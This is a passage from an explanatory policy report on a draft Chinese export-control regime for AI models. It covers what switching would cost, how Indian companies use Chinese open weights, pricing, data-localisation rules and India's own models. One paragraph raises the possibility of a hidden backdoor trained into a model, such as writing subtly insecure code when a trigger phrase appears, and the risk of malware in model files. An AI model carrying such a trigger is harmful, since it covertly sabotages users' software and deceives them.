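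European regulators have mostly objected to DeepSeek's app rather than to its weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. This objection doesn't apply to a company that runs the weights on its own servers, because no data goes to China.

### Who could switch, and at what cost

The Warsaw start-up could switch cheaply. Suppose it fine-tunes a replacement with 3 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of insurance claims. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this takes:

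6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A modern data-centre chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need two and a half hours. In practice several chips would share the job because the model has to fit in their memory, but computing would still cost little. Most of the cost would be staff time, since the start-up would have to test the new model on old claims, rewrite instructions that suited Qwen, and perhaps convince its insurance customers that the results were still reliable. This might take a few weeks if the company had kept its training examples and tests in good order, but would take much longer if it had kept only the finished model.

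Companies that use the largest Chinese models through hosting providers could move to American closed models and pay more. In the summer, CEPA said Kimi K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was not far behind in ability. Companies that chose open weights to keep their data in-house would have to give up that protection or accept a weaker model.

American services can also become unavailable. The American export controls of June covered any foreigner's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two days after the controls began, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Qwen, according to an article in Lawfare. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A foreign company that switched from Chinese open models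 to an American closed one would avoid the risk of losing future Chinese upgrades, but would risk losing a service it uses every day.

A Chinese model is harder to replace when more of the technology around it is also Chinese. Another article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold in Africa. Ethiopia couldn't do without its network, and it needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits a government that runs a Chinese model on a Chinese cloud with Chinese engineers, but it's a poor fit for the Warsaw start-up, which can keep running its old model for as long as it likes while it tests a new one.

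The Frankfurt host and the researchers who study the largest models would have the most trouble. The host could offer other open models on the same chips, but so could its competitors, and customers would probably pay less for those models than for the best open one. The researchers could keep working on Kimi K3.1 Pro for years. To study the internals of a stronger model, they would need a Western developer to publish one, or a private agreement with a company that had decided not to publish its own.

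## What the draft means for Indian enterprises

Three days after the ministries published the draft, Business Standard ran an analysis by Harsh Shivam of how the controls could affect open-weight models. Shivam wrote that they could leave Indian businesses that use models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba uncertain about future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use. Shivam added that the final rules would determine which technologies need approval and how licensing applies to transfers abroad.

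Commercial use is the smallest of these concerns, because the draft doesn't change the licences under which Indian companies already hold Chinese weights. Overseas deployment matters mainly to companies that want a Chinese developer to install an unpublished model on Indian servers. Uncertainty over future releases could affect many more companies, depending on how many use the largest Chinese models.

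### How much Indian companies use Chinese models

The best account of Indian use is a July 2026 Nikkei Asia article, which KrASIA republished as *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite*. Puneet Kumar, who heads Mirae Asset's venture capital business in India, said that several consumer start-ups used Chinese open-weight models and cut costs by an "order of magnitude". The dating app Schmooze uses Qwen. Its founder, Vidya Madhavan, starts with closed models to learn what good results look like, then tries to match them more cheaply with a tuned open model. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said start-ups and developers were the first to adopt the models, while larger companies were still deliberating.

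This evidence is thin. It comes from an investor, a founder and a lawyer, and there appears to be no published survey of how many Indian companies use Chinese weights or for how much of their work. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, also describes Indian companies as increasingly switching to Chinese models, but it cites the same Nikkei article.

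Other writers doubt that India has moved towards China. India's World wrote that the country, though frustrated with Washington, "hasn't turned to China either" because of the unresolved border dispute. Just Security saw no desire to shift to Chinese models. India is reportedly Anthropic's second-largest market, and Anthropic's customers there include Air India and the payment company Razorpay. Both accounts could be right if start-ups use Chinese models while large companies mostly buy American ones.

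Indian companies can use Chinese models without dealing with a Chinese company. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's models from data centres in southern India, and the Indian cloud company Krutrim began hosting them in early 2025. Some Indian models are also based on Chinese ones. In 2025 the Mumbai company Fractal built its 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, Fathom-R1, on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Customers of these companies might not think of themselves as depending on China.

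The savings are large enough to explain the interest. In July, DeepSeek's models on Microsoft's Indian servers cost $0.19 to $1.74 per million input tokens and $0.51 to $5.40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 series started at $5 and $30. A start-up that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million would have paid at least $11,000 for GPT-5.5, but about $290 to $2,800 for DeepSeek. At its starting prices, GPT-5.5 was therefore about 4 to 38 times as expensive, a range that includes Kumar's order of magnitude.

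### Data, languages and distrust

Data rules give Indian banks a particular reason to prefer open weights to a Chinese API. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a transaction abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within a day. Sridharan (2026), in *What Silicon Valley’s Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*, points out that India's data protection rules also let the government decide where personal data may be sent. Sridharan would therefore run anything that involves a customer's account on an open-weight model in the bank's own data centre.

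The draft does not control Chinese APIs, but they are the hardest way for an Indian bank to use a Chinese model. Microsoft's Indian service avoids the problem because the data stays in India. However, Microsoft can host a Chinese model only if it can get the weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing the weights of its largest models, Microsoft would need a private licence from Moonshot, and Moonshot would need an export licence from MOFCOM.

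A Chinese open model may also answer differently through its developer's API than when another company hosts it. The Indian opinion article *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Chinese open models gave mostly neutral answers when other companies hosted them, but censored answers when their developers hosted them. This difference would seldom matter to a bank, but it might matter to a newspaper or a school.

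Indian languages give companies another reason to want models they can modify. Alibaba lists Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and several other Indian languages among the 119 that its Qwen3 models support, but the models may still misunderstand a customer who switches between Hindi and English in one sentence. A company that holds the weights can train the model on its own recorded calls. It could also start from an Indian model. Sridharan puts the price of Sarvam-105B, from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, at about ₹4 per million input tokens and ₹16 per million output tokens. At July's exchange rate, the output price is about 17 US cents, less than a third of what DeepSeek charges for V4.1-Flash off-peak.

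The Indian government strongly distrusts Chinese technology, but it has restricted apps and investment more than model weights. After a deadly border clash in 2020, it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and tightened its restrictions on Chinese investment. It eased the investment restrictions in March 2026. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The same week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers.

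According to *Let's make China work for us, securely*, large Indian companies and regulators avoid Chinese weights because they suspect backdoors. The article calls this a category error, since a file of numbers on an Indian server has no connection to its developer. Running a model in India does prevent data from leaking to China, but it would not remove a flaw trained into the model, such as writing subtly insecure code when a certain phrase appears. The article acknowledges such hidden triggers but notes that closed models could have them too. Narendran raises the separate risk of malware in the files that come with a model. A bank can reduce that risk by using a file format that holds only numbers and cannot run code.

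### A bank with a fine-tuned Qwen model

Suppose a private bank in Mumbai answers customers' questions with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba published in April 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The bank has fine-tuned the model on its own call records and runs it on its own servers. The draft changes nothing for this model, and the RBI has far more power over how the bank uses it than MOFCOM does.

The bank then wants a successor from a public site, and Qwen4-35B-A3B is already available. It is far below the size limit. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of the computation threshold. Alibaba could therefore very probably publish a similar model without a licence. Even if a licence were needed, Alibaba, not the bank, would have to apply for it.

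The bank's own procedures would probably delay the upgrade more than Chinese law. The Indian Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that companies that change models face new performance testing, retraining and regulatory certification. A bank that needs four months for this work, and does it every year or two, would hardly notice a three-week wait for an automatic licence.

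If the bank instead wants a private licence to run the closed Qwen4-Max on its own servers, Alibaba would have to register the transfer under current rules. Once the catalogue takes effect, Alibaba would need an ordinary export licence, which could take nine weeks or more and which officials could refuse. Later updates could need export licences of their own, so the bank's contract should cover what happens if Alibaba can't deliver them.

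MOFCOM has suggested easier licensing for models that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad. But Alibaba closed its Mumbai data centre in 2024, so this route would meet the bank's need to keep data in India only if Alibaba served it from India again.

Indian rules could also complicate the purchase. In July 2020 the government required bidders from countries that share a land border with India to register with a government committee before competing for public contracts, including those of state-owned banks. A state-owned bank buying from Alibaba would have to check how much of this rule still applies now that relations between India and China have improved. If the bank downloads a published model instead, there is no bidder to register. Chinese and Indian rules therefore both make a free download easier than a private purchase.

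### India's own models and policy

The government's main programme for building Indian models is the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), the mission has approved 20 models from 12 start-ups. Sarvam and BharatGen have released several each, and ZenteiQ has released two small ones, Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. Other companies, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, are due to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months.

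An official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The figure is hard to interpret without the name of a test. If the best model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and an Indian one answers 72 percent, the Indian model has 80 percent of the leader's score but makes nearly three times as many mistakes. That might be acceptable for routine calls in Tamil, but probably not for a coding agent working through a long task. In June the research firm Bernstein concluded that India had no globally competitive model of its own, according to China Money Network's *China’s Low-Cost AI Push Challenges India’s Dependence on Foreign Models* (2026).

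The government has also been slow to spend money on the programme. By KrASIA's figures, it spent ₹190 million in the year to March 2025, about 3 percent of that year's allocation, and ₹3.79 billion the next year, about 19 percent. The two years' spending comes to less than 4 percent of the five-year budget. Officials say spending will rise with the use of graphics processors, which took time to buy.

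The Chinese draft has so far interrupted no services, and there is little sign that it has changed Indian policy. In November officials said the government might tell critical departments, such as those in defence and aerospace, to avoid frontier models from non-Indian companies. But Business Standard's report of those plans doesn't mention the draft, and the policy has an earlier cause. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, which interrupted services that Indian companies were paying for.

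The IT ministry's other statements also give little sign that it was responding to the draft. In September, ministry sources said there was no reason to slow India's AI push and that the focus was on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On 8 October, eight days before the draft, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked it to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

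No Indian company appears to have announced dropping Chinese models or stocking up on them because of the draft. Companies seldom publicise such decisions, so this is weak evidence that purchasing hasn't changed.

Well before October, Indian analysts had advised preparing for Chinese restrictions. *Let's make China work for us, securely* warned in July that Beijing might curtail access to its leading models within 18 months, and recommended that India have several competing hosting companies that could run models from any country. These companies would still use American-designed chips, as the article admits, so India would remain exposed to US restrictions. Thakker (2026), in *Distillation Under TRUST*, proposes working more closely with the United States through a "corridor" for distilling American models. That could give Indian developers a lawful alternative to Chinese base models, but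 it would also tie them more closely to the government that cut off access in June.

### Whether Indian companies need the largest models

Many Indian companies could lose nothing if Chinese developers stopped publishing all models above the frontier thresholds. Sorting complaints, reading scanned forms and answering routine questions don't require 2 trillion parameters. According to a US commission paper described by longform.social, small, task-specific models matter most for businesses. The paper cites Nvidia research in which small models do most of the routine work inside AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. The Nvidia researchers were arguing for small models rather than surveying companies, but they estimated that such models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the calls in three open-source agents.

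In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that Beijing would introduce gradual restrictions, probably from late 2028. The largest models might need a commercial licence for use outside China, while smaller ones would stay free to keep developers in the Chinese ecosystem. The draft resembles that forecast but came two years earlier, and its automatic licence is milder than the commercial licence they predicted. They advise India to keep access to several families of models and to build its own strength in applications, data and fine-tuning. Bernstein similarly recommends specialised models for health care, manufacturing and finance. A company can make such models from a 30-billion-parameter base model, which it could get from China, the United States or, increasingly, India.

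The argument is weakest for India's software services industry. Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services sell programming work to clients around the world, so a coding agent that fails less often saves them expensive staff time. These companies have the most use for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, particularly when a client won't let its code leave a private server. Many already buy American models and could keep working without new Chinese ones, but they would have less bargaining power over price and fewer options if the US government restricted access again.
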